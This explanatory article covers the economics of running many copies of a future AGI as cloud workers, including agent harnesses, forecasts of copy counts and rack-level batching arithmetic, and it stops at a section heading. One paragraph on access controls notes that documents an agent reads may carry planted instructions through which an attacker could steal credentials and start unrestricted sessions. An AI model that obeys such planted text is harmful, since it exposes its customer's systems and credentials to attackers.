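# Running many copies of AGI as on-demand cloud workers: economics and task allocation

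## What it would mean to hire AGI from the cloud

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any work a human professional can do. No system met that definition by December 2026. If one did, and it was software, its owner could run many copies of it on rented computers in data centres, much as companies already rent storage and web servers. A customer with a large job could hire a thousand copies for an afternoon. Companies sell today's weaker AI systems in roughly this way, so the mechanics of hiring are fairly well understood, but the economics are much less so.

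The systems in question are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions are good. The weights hold the model's skills, and their owner can copy them like any other file. Inference is running the trained model to do work. According to the research institute Epoch AI, training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips most common in AI, while each running instance needs a few dozen.

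A model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Tokens can be used to roughly compare a model's output with a person's working time. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and a million tokens is about a month of work. Nobody knows how a token of model output compares with a word of human thought, so the conversion is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

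A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment: the instructions, the customer's documents and whatever the model has written so far on the job. Every model has a limit, called the context window, on how much text it can take in at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that reasoning often deteriorates well before the text reaches that limit. A copy, or instance, is one running stream of work with its own context. Forty copies of a model can work on forty different jobs using the same weights, and often the same chips.

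To be useful as a worker, a model has to do more than answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model plus a program called a harness, which passes the model's requests to tools such as a browser or a code editor and returns the results.

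### One job, from request to shutdown

Suppose an accounting firm wants someone to check 4,000 supplier invoices against the contracts behind them. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes how to hire an agent built on Claude, the company's model. The firm first defines the agent by choosing its model, standing instructions and tools. It then chooses an environment, usually a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer in the cloud where the agent can run programs and edit files. Finally, it starts a session, which is one agent running on one task and is the equivalent of a hired worker.

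The work then runs in a loop. The harness gathers the instructions, the list of tools and the job's history, and sends them to the chips that run the model. The model may reply with a request to open a folder of invoices. The harness carries out that request in the sandbox, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) points out that every call rebuilds the context from scratch, because nothing persists at the inference layer between calls. So between steps, the copy exists only as a stored record.

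The firm can send more instructions while the agent works, or interrupt it. When the agent finishes, it returns a list of discrepancies. Somebody at the firm checks whether the list is good enough to use (a step called verification), and the firm then deletes the session. The weights are unchanged, and the chips go on serving other customers.

OpenAI sells much the same arrangement. Its *Architecture* describes a harness that OpenAI hosts, an optional environment that the customer may supply, and the customer's own application, which submits tasks and collects results. When the customer supplies the computer, dismissing the worker takes two steps. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that deleting the session does not stop the machine, so the customer has to shut it down separately.

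### How a copy differs from an employee

The firm could also have split the invoices into forty batches and started forty sessions. How quickly a provider can start them depends partly on how its system is built. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which every session had its own container, an isolated environment for running software, and could not begin work until the container had booted and loaded the customer's files. The engineers then moved the harness out of the container and let each agent request a container only when it needed one. The median wait for the first token of a reply fell by roughly 60 percent, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest one in twenty sessions exceed, fell by more than 90 percent.

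The same redesign made copies easy to stop and replace. The record of the job now sits outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one reads the record and continues from the last event. A human auditor who falls ill halfway through a job takes home much that was never written down, whereas a replacement copy can use everything in the record. In principle, a customer could also give one half-finished record to ten copies and get ten workers with the same experience of the case. Copies also need no nights or weekends off. Anthropic's service runs sessions on a recurring schedule as well as on demand, though the company describes tasks that take minutes or hours, not the weeks that a human project may take.

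Because the weights are identical, every copy begins each job with the same skills. A firm that tests one copy on invoices therefore learns a lot about the rest, which would not be true of forty new clerks. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs may produce different outputs even at the setting that minimises randomness. The copies also share any blind spot in the weights, which is likely to show up in every batch, whereas forty clerks would tend to make different mistakes.

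Unless developers build them in, a copy lacks some things that employers take for granted in a person, most importantly lasting memory. Doing a job does not change the model's weights, so a copy that learns in March that a supplier always bills twice will not know it in April. Developers work around this by storing records of past sessions, having the model write notes to files, or using compaction, in which the model replaces a long context with a summary. Anthropic concedes that these methods can fail because it is hard to predict which details a later step will need. Working files are also temporary. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* lists a 12-hour limit on how long the company's coding service keeps a prepared container for reuse.

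A copy also has no access to the customer's systems until the customer grants it. OpenAI runs its cloud coding agent offline by default and removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work. Anthropic keeps login credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. These precautions are needed because a document the agent reads may contain planted instructions, and an attacker who obtained the credentials that way could start unrestricted sessions and give them work. Setting up access takes staff time, but the firm does most of that work once and can then use the same arrangement for the next thousand copies.

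Unlike a human contractor, a copy cannot sign an agreement, carry insurance or lose a lawsuit, so the customer, the provider or an insurer has to bear the loss when its work is wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that underwriting liability will remain a human job, along with setting goals and verifying results, even where machines do everything else. This is an economic argument about where human work keeps its value, and courts and legislatures could assign liability differently.

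### From copied minds to the drop-in remote worker

People were discussing the economics of copyable workers before the technology existed. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone learns to write an intelligent program from scratch. Such an "upload" could be copied, and the copies could start work without any upbringing or schooling.

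Hanson worked through the consequences for a single contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy can earn enough to cover a minimum standard of living and the repayments on a loan for its hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she and others like her keep making copies, so wages for contract law fall towards the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of her. Hanson also expected limits, because copies of the same person think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades, and because people learn most of what they know about a job from co-workers. He asked which copies the law should punish for a crime that one of them commits. He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, whose premise is that one can train an emulated worker for a job and copy it a million times.

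A copy of a language model's weights brings broad general training but no knowledge of the firm, whereas an uploaded lawyer would bring her clients, her habits and her memory of last year's disputes. The model also draws no wage, so its minimum price is the cost of running the chips rather than the cost of a life worth living.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay gave the current version of the idea its name, the "drop-in remote worker". This agent would join a company like a new hire, go through onboarding, message colleagues, use the company's software and work alone for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner argued that firms have to rebuild their procedures to use weaker models, which is slow, whereas a drop-in worker would fit the procedures they already have for people. The economic value of AI might therefore jump when such a worker arrived. The argument is persuasive about access, because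 firms issue accounts to new staff every week, but less so about memory, because much of an employee's usefulness comes from months of accumulated knowledge of a particular workplace, which a fresh copy lacks.

### Three definitions and the labour force each implies

How large a workforce the cloud could supply depends on what "AGI" includes, and writers disagree about that. Defining AGI by its ability to do professional work covers lawyers, engineers and analysts, but leaves it unclear whether surgeons and dentists, who work with their hands, are included. Aschenbrenner uses a more precise definition that covers all jobs people could do remotely. Copies of such a system could fill any job done entirely at a computer, but no others. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also starts from cognitive work but assumes that machines will soon do physical work as well, so it can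 simply add machines to human labour in its formula for national output. Without that assumption, the machines would add only to the supply of desk workers.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing capacity, or compute, into every kind of useful work. For each type of work ω, the quantity done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. AGI has arrived when α is finite for all work, physical work included. The labour force is then no fixed number of workers, because compute buys different amounts of different work. Take some invented figures: a data centre supplies 1,000 units of compute, matching one contract checker takes 1 unit and matching one plumber takes 500. The building holds 1,000 contract checkers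 or two plumbers.

Restrepo states that work AGI can do may not be worth giving to it, and people may keep doing work that needs a lot of compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this point to physical work. Perception and handling objects come easily to people but can require enormous computation, so essential physical jobs could stay human for a long time even in a growing economy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that the definition of AGI makes sense for every occupation. Spectators value athletes partly for human struggle, and it is hard to say how much compute would replace that. Restrepo answers a similar worry about therapists by saying that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, at a high α. Thompson and colleagues propose a looser test, under which AGI exists once compute can do some set of tasks, possibly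 excluding athletics, that is large enough for output to grow without limit.

The broadest of the three definitions comes from the economist Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*. He counts only a system that can do every task any human can do, including rare skills and, through a robot, physical tasks. Each unit of AI labour could then replace a person in any job. Weights are easy to copy but robots have to be built, so physical work would depend on factories as well as chips. Cunningham also uses the definition to answer the common objection that some essential task will still need people and hold up production. If so, he replies, AGI has not arrived yet. Some of the disagreement over what AGI would do to the economy is therefore about what the word means, as he partly suspects.

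A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI work that matches one person's output on a stated set of tasks over a stated time. One fast copy might equal several such workers at drafting contracts but none at fitting pipes, so a headcount such as Aschenbrenner's "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" is hard to interpret without knowing which jobs it covers.

### Where agents stand in December 2026

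Customers can now hire agents on the terms described above, but they cannot yet hire AGI. One measure of how far agents fall short is the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance assignments. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours a project (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human evaluators count a project as automated only if the agent's result is at least as good as the paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). The July leader was Anthropic's Fable 5, with about twice the score of the runner-up. Developers have released stronger models since, so the rate is probably higher by now. But the projects are well defined and self-contained, and Brand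 and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that success on such tasks would not show that an agent can take over a whole profession. Hiring more copies of an agent does not by itself overcome its limits, because the copies all have the same weights and largely the same weaknesses.

If better models do close it, the importance of being able to hire AGI from the cloud would depend on four things. The first is how many copies the available chips could run at once. The second is what their work would cost, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking it. The third is how a job would be divided among copies and people when some parts have to wait for others. The fourth is how much total economic output would grow if contract checkers became plentiful while plumbers remained scarce.

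## Estimates of how many copies could run

Estimates of how many copies of an AGI could work at once nearly all come from one division:

number of workers = available compute ÷ compute per human-equivalent worker

Both quantities are rates, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for every token, so the second quantity splits into two factors:

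N = C ÷ (f × r)

Here N is the number of workers, C is the available compute in FLOP/s, f is the FLOP a model needs per token, and r is the number of tokens per second that would match one person's work. A company knows how many chips it has, and a developer knows f for its own models. But r depends on how efficiently an AGI would work. No AGI exists to measure, so forecasters have estimated r in very different ways.

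### A worked case: GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many tasks OpenAI could have GPT-4, its best model at the time, do at once. His post *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, published on Planned Obsolescence, starts from the chips used to train GPT-4, since they can also run it afterwards.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson assumed that it took four months, which is about 10⁷ seconds, so the chips were delivering

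C = 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

To get f, he assumed that OpenAI had followed the Chinchilla rule, a finding by DeepMind researchers about how to split a training budget between model size and training text. Under the rule, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with W weights needs 6 × W × 20W = 120W² FLOP to train. Setting that equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives W = 5 × 10¹¹, or 500 billion weights. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so f is 2W, or 10¹² FLOP.

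Dividing C by f gives 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allotted 10 tokens a second to each task, so 300,000 tasks could run in parallel.

The figure of 10 tokens a second comes from Davidson's definition of an expert-level AI, in which each token the AI produces is as useful as a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought. GPT-4 fell far short of that standard, so the 300,000 are streams of text. They would be workers only if a much better model cost the same to run.

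The algebra also explains why Davidson expected the number of copies to climb. If training takes T seconds, then N = 120W² ÷ (T × 2W × r), which simplifies to 60W ÷ (T × r). A model with ten times the weights needs ten times as much compute to run but a hundred times as much to train, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. On that logic, GPT-5 would run on millions of tasks at once and GPT-6 on tens of millions. Davidson argued that if GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's average researcher, the company's research workforce would grow by a factor of 100,000.

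### The forecasts of 2022 to 2024

A year before Davidson, Holden Karnofsky made a similar estimate in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposed that a system able to do anything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036. His numbers came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a guide to how much compute such a system would need. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the compute used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

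Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies running for a year measures total work, so the number that could run at once depends on how long they run. A developer whose chips finished the training in four months could use them to run about a billion copies at once for the next four. Karnofsky also assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure would cut 300 million to 30 million. He pointed out that adopting all her central assumptions would instead raise the count, because training would also need far more compute.

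*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a forum post, bases its estimate on chip speeds instead of theoretical FLOP. It says one H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, produces about 2,000 tokens a second when running a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 24,000 of these chips. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the training cluster could run 1.2 million copies of the model. The post assumes the same ratio of training compute to running compute would hold for an AGI.

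Aschenbrenner derived his figure of 100 million human-equivalents from GPU rental and token prices. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he expected AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, the GPU generation before the H100, by 2027. An A100 rented for about $1 an hour, and $1 bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so 30 million A100s would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match roughly 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded this to 200 million, then halved it to leave chips free for experiments.

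He assumed that an AGI's tokens would cost about as much as GPT-4 Turbo's. He defended this by noting that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, so efficiency gains had offset the growth in model size. Davidson more cautiously assumed that the cost per token would rise with model size.

Aschenbrenner also considered running fewer copies at higher speed. He cited an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy running k² times faster. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, so total output falls to a fifth. Aschenbrenner thought that about a million researchers at 100 times human speed might be worth the loss, since some work has to be done in sequence.

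In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined "powerful AI" partly by how many copies could run: the resources that trained it could run "millions of instances", each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He gave no calculation for this number but said it matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. If speed translated fully into output, each million instances would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, though Amodei warned that slow software and the physical world might prevent that. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses to illustrate a discussion of national security.

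Most of these forecasts are in the millions or hundreds of millions of copies. They are not independent, because four of the five start with the compute used to train a model and assume that the same compute then runs copies. None of the five is based on data about how many tokens a model uses to do an hour of a person's work.

### Three yardsticks for one worker

The oldest approach is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and assume that an AGI would need about the same. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the usual figure of around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but Karnofsky uses 10¹⁴, so the estimate is rough. This approach does not depend on any particular AI design. However, software could need more or less computation than the brain. A pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the computation an accountant's brain uses, while early face-recognition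 programs used a great deal of computation and still performed badly.

A second yardstick is the speed at which people speak or think, converted into tokens. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), put ordinary speech at 150 words a minute, or about 200 tokens. Aschenbrenner's figure for thought was about 100 tokens a minute, and Epoch AI has used 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which is five times Aschenbrenner's rate. The larger problem is that models often write thousands of tokens to answer a question that a person answers at a glance.

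The third yardstick is the number of tokens a model uses to complete tasks that people have been timed doing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published such data for software work, and Epoch AI used it to estimate that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Barak had guessed almost exactly this range three years earlier. He multiplied about 10,000 tokens an hour for speech by 10 to 100 to allow for silent reasoning and for running a model several times and picking the best answer.

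Counting by tasks has problems too, since it works only for tasks the model can finish and it is not obvious which tokens to count. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures for agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. In an average eight-hour run, the agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000. Reading a token costs much less than writing one, especially when the provider can reuse earlier processing, but counting only written tokens leaves out most of the text an agent handles. Even so, counting by tasks deserves the most weight because it is the only method based on work that both people and models have done.

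### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

By 2025, forecasters could study a real fleet of chips instead of a projected one. That October, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy by running GPT-5 on tasks its models could already do.

Epoch AI first estimated the number of tokens, in two ways. From press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about 480,000 of which were running models for users. Chips generate text at well below their peak speed, so Epoch AI assumed that these ran at 5 to 30 percent of peak, or about 10²⁵ FLOP a day in total. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion weights on each token, so a token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. The chips serving users could therefore produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

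The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software developers who buy access to the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, so Epoch AI's figure is at least the right order of magnitude for a large AI company.

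Epoch AI then divided OpenAI's daily token output by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's workday, which it estimated in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 uses between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

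For comparison, Epoch AI divided the fleet's 10²⁵ FLOP a day by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and got about 100,000 workers. Its post calls this around 500 times smaller than the main estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 70 times smaller. Even that overstates the gap, because the 100,000 would work around the clock while the 7 million would each work eight hours a day. With eight-hour shifts, the brain-based estimate rises to about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of the main estimate.

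Epoch AI's inputs can also be used to check Davidson's forecast for GPT-5. He assumed the model would have ten times as many weights as GPT-4 and so need about 10¹³ FLOP per token. Epoch AI's estimate is 17 to 100 times lower. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would supply 22 million streams at Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second per stream, while his formula gives 3 million. His forecast was too low mostly because tokens turned out to need much less compute than he assumed.

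### Estimates for the whole world

Milkweed estimated how many workers all the world's AI chips could supply. From METR's data he calculated that about $80 of model use, at developers' prices, did 13 hours of human work. That is about $6 an hour, half of Amazon's cloud price for an H100, so he concluded that half an hour of chip time replaces an hour of human work. Nvidia's installed base at the end of 2024 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 8 million workers. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so even a model that could do all of their work would have added less than 1 percent to their number.

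This calculation is sensitive to the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, the same $6 would buy two hours of chip time, and the world's chips would supply 2 million workers.

Milkweed expected the share to rise to 10 percent in 2026 and 100 percent in 2027 if the cost of running models kept falling tenfold a year. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, found no such jump. It assumes 6 million H200-type chips worldwide, with 60 percent of them running models. Eight chips produce about 3,000 tokens a second at peak and half that on average, since providers keep spare capacity for busy periods. The post allots each worker 100 tokens a second, roughly the speed of leading agents at the time, so eight chips support 15 workers and the chips running models worldwide support 6.8 million.

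A given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but the prices of the newest models had not fallen in the same way, so a customer who always buys the best model saves much less. The post assumes that customers want the newest models, which is why the rise that Milkweed projected did not appear.

The post checks its result against revenue and electricity. AI companies were earning about $90 billion a year, enough to pay for 5 million to 11 million workers at the prices of the leading models, and the available power would support about 15 million. These checks are weaker than they look because the revenue estimate is based on 40 hours a week per worker, while the estimate from chips counts each continuously running stream as one worker. If the chips served workers in three eight-hour shifts, they would support about 20 million.

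With that correction, the post and Epoch AI agree closely on how many tokens a worker needs per day. A hundred tokens a second for eight hours is 2.9 million tokens, and Epoch AI's median is 2.7 million. The agreement is partly luck, since the post's figure is based on an agent's speed and Epoch AI's blends two measures. Milkweed reports that the stock of chips was doubling every year. If that continued, the stock could have supported 30 million to 40 million eight-hour workers by December 2026, equal in number to 3 to 4 percent of the world's knowledge workers. That estimate assumes newer models need no more compute for each hour of work they replace.

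| Estimate | Compute counted | One worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ FLOP, one future training run | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 300 million for a year |
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training hardware | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, 2024 | 24,000 H100s | 40 tokens a second | 1.2 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Tens of millions of A100s in 2027, half of them kept for research | 100 tokens a minute | 100 million |
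| Milkweed | The world's AI chips at the end of 2024 | Half an hour of H100 time per hour of work | 8 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | A blend of thinking speed and tokens per task | 7 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, 2026 | 60 percent of the world's AI chips | 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |

The later estimates are lower than most of the forecasts, even though two of these estimates cover the whole world. Much of the difference comes from how tokens are converted into workers. Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour would equal 170 million people thinking at 100 tokens a minute, but only 1 million to 10 million workers using tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

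### Does each copy need its own hardware?

Barak objected in 2022 to the idea that a developer can clone an AI as many times as it likes. He argued that making many copies would be hard because models already needed dozens of GPUs just to store their weights, and later models would need more. If every copy needed its own set of 24 chips, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would run only 20,000 copies, far fewer than the estimates above.

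In a footnote, Davidson agreed that OpenAI did not have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's weights, but pointed out that copies can share a set. Each additional copy takes up a little of the chips' time and some memory for its own context, which is small next to the memory the weights need.

Part of Barak's objection still holds, because there is a minimum scale. Someone who wants a single copy has to load the whole model, so one worker needs nearly as much hardware as dozens. The minimum has also risen. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that the largest models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, probably had several trillion weights each and needed several terabytes of fast memory in one tightly linked group of chips. Many older systems are too small to run such models efficiently. Estimates that add up all the world's chips, as Milkweed's does,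 therefore include some that could not run a leading model at a reasonable cost.

### The first AGI could be expensive to run

A more serious objection is that the first AGI might need far more compute per worker than current models do. Developers can often get better work from a model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Barak's example was AlphaCode, a programming system that generated millions of candidate solutions to a problem and filtered them down to ten. If a laboratory first matched human professionals with methods like these, it would have an AGI but could run few copies of it.

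If a system needs 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work, r in the formula's denominator rises 1,000-fold, and Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers falls to 7,000. That many workers, about the workforce of one large company, would have little effect on the wider economy unless OpenAI assigned them all to something like AI research.

Barak's guesses lead to similarly small numbers. He thought a system able to replace remote workers might need 10 trillion to 100 trillion weights and might process 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. At 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one worker would need between 6 × 10¹⁴ and 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The fleet that Epoch AI described could run between 2,000 and 200,000 such workers around the clock. This calculation probably overstates the computation each worker needs, because many current models use only a small part of their weights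 on each token.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* accepts as a counterpoint that a group of weaker models working together might reach AGI before any single model does. Each instance would then need more hardware, so fewer could run when AGI arrived.

The shortage might not last long. Milkweed reports that the price of GPT-4-level output fell about 400-fold in less than two years, from roughly $40 to $0.10 per million tokens. The frontier customers described earlier missed most of this saving because they kept moving to better models, but it would apply to AGI, which is a fixed level of ability that developers could make cheaper. If prices fell more slowly, by tenfold a year, a system that started out 1,000 times too expensive would be cheap enough in three years. The trend might not continue, because past savings came partly from training small models to imitate large ones,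 and it is unclear how small a model can be and still do everything a professional does.

### Workers at some tasks and not at others

Epoch AI estimated that on tasks GPT-5 can do, OpenAI's chips could produce as much work as 7 million people. It stressed that this does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees. For tasks GPT-5 cannot do at all, the equivalent number of workers is zero, however many chips OpenAI has.

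The count also depends on the task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, so the same chips match many more translators than programmers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that agents are 10 to 100 times as productive as a person when writing code or documents, which would raise its count from 6.8 million workers to between 68 million and 680 million. It offers little evidence for that multiplier, but better evidence that agents are slow at some other tasks. In tests where they operated ordinary desktop software with a mouse and keyboard, agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

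With an AGI, no task would have an estimate of zero copies, but the estimates would still differ between tasks. The tasks that models learn last may also use the most tokens. If so, an average taken from the tasks models can do today would overstate the size of the eventual workforce.

### Which input matters most

For an existing fleet, the estimated number of copies depends most on the measure used. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's chips, 19 trillion tokens or 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and assumes each worker does an eight-hour day.

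| Yardstick for one worker | Workers |
|---|---|
| The brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 350,000 |
| METR's tasks, at 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| 100 tokens a second | 6.6 million |
| 10 tokens a second | 66 million |
| Thought at 380 words a minute | 80 million |
| Thought at 100 tokens a minute | 400 million |

The highest estimate is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the amount of hardware is small by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has between 800,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents in total, a range of less than a factor of two. Its ranges for how fully the chips are used and for FLOP per token each span a factor of six.

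The number of chips and the compute per token are much less certain in forecasts for later years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, and that these could carry out a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Suppose the chips' owners instead used them to run copies of an AGI, with each copy generating 100 tokens a second. If the AGI needed no more compute per token than the leading models of early 2026, the chips would support about 560 million eight-hour workers. If developers followed the Chinchilla rule, a training run of that size would produce a model with nearly 90 trillion weights, and the same chips would support about 16 million eight-hour workers.

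*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* makes a more optimistic projection of 1.4 billion workers by 2030. It assumes ten times as many chips as in 2026 and models that are 14 times as efficient. Those two factors alone would raise the number of workers from 6.8 million to about 950 million, so the projection must also rely on further gains.

Evidence so far suggests that compute per token stays flat or falls as models become more capable. By these estimates, GPT-5 needs less compute per token than GPT-4 did, despite being much more capable. But newer models also tend to write far more tokens before they answer, which offsets part of the saving. An AGI that needed no more compute per token than GPT-5 would still supply few workers if it had to reason a hundred times as long to do an hour of human work.

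## How copies share chips and how a provider sizes the fleet

Chips work in groups in practice, so a provider can't accurately size its fleet by dividing its total chips by the needs of one worker. The number of copies a group can run depends on how much text each copy keeps in context, how fast its customer wants it to work, and how evenly jobs arrive. A provider would need to know all of this to work out how many chips to set aside for a customer who was promised a thousand copies for an afternoon.

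### Reading, writing and stored context

When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole input, a stage called prefill. They can work on all the input tokens at once, so prefill keeps their arithmetic units busy and its speed depends on their FLOP/s. The chips then write the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This stage is called decoding. At every step they have to fetch the model's weights from memory, and when they serve a single copy they do only a couple of operations with each weight. Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips can read from memory.

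During prefill the chips also compute numbers for each token that later tokens need to refer back to it. They keep these numbers in memory, in the key-value cache. This cache is the copy's stored context, and without it the chips would have to process the entire text again for each new token. The cache's size depends heavily on the model's design. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 32 GB for a 128,000-token request to Qwen3-32B, a popular open model. Kimi K2.6 is about thirty times larger but compresses its cache, and the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply about 4.5 GB for the same length of text.

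Providers save money by batching, which means decoding for many copies in the same step. The chips fetch the weights once per step and use them to write one token for every copy in the batch, so adding copies spreads each fetch over more tokens. Batching doesn't reduce the work of fetching stored contexts, because each copy has its own and the chips have to fetch them separately.

### How many users one rack can serve

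Epoch AI did the arithmetic for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on its index in May 2026. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at half a byte each. The rack's memory delivers 576 TB a second, so fetching the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. A 1,000-token reply needs 1,000 fetches, which take 868 milliseconds whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred.

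Each user with an 8,000-token input adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic for the stored context and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, 1 of which is prefill. Providers can overlap the two kinds of work. While decoding keeps the memory busy, the idle arithmetic units start on the next batch's inputs. The time to complete a batch of B users is then whichever total is longer:

t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds

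With B users, the rack writes 1,000 × B tokens per batch. At 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. At 869 users, the two totals are equal, at about 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, so doubling the number of users doubles the batch time. Total output stays the same, and each user's copy runs at half the speed.

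Longer inputs lower the limit because the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another grows with the square of the input length, while memory traffic grows only linearly. At 25,000 tokens, the rack stops benefiting from more users at about 130.

Real chips fall short of these figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture, and found that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the rack's estimated output from more than 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

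The limits of 870 and 130 users come from the uncorrected model. Fixed delays raise the best batch size, since more users can share them. Speculative decoding lowers the best batch size. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. The limit for a working rack could therefore differ a lot from either number, but the effect of context length would remain.

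### Fast copies or many copies

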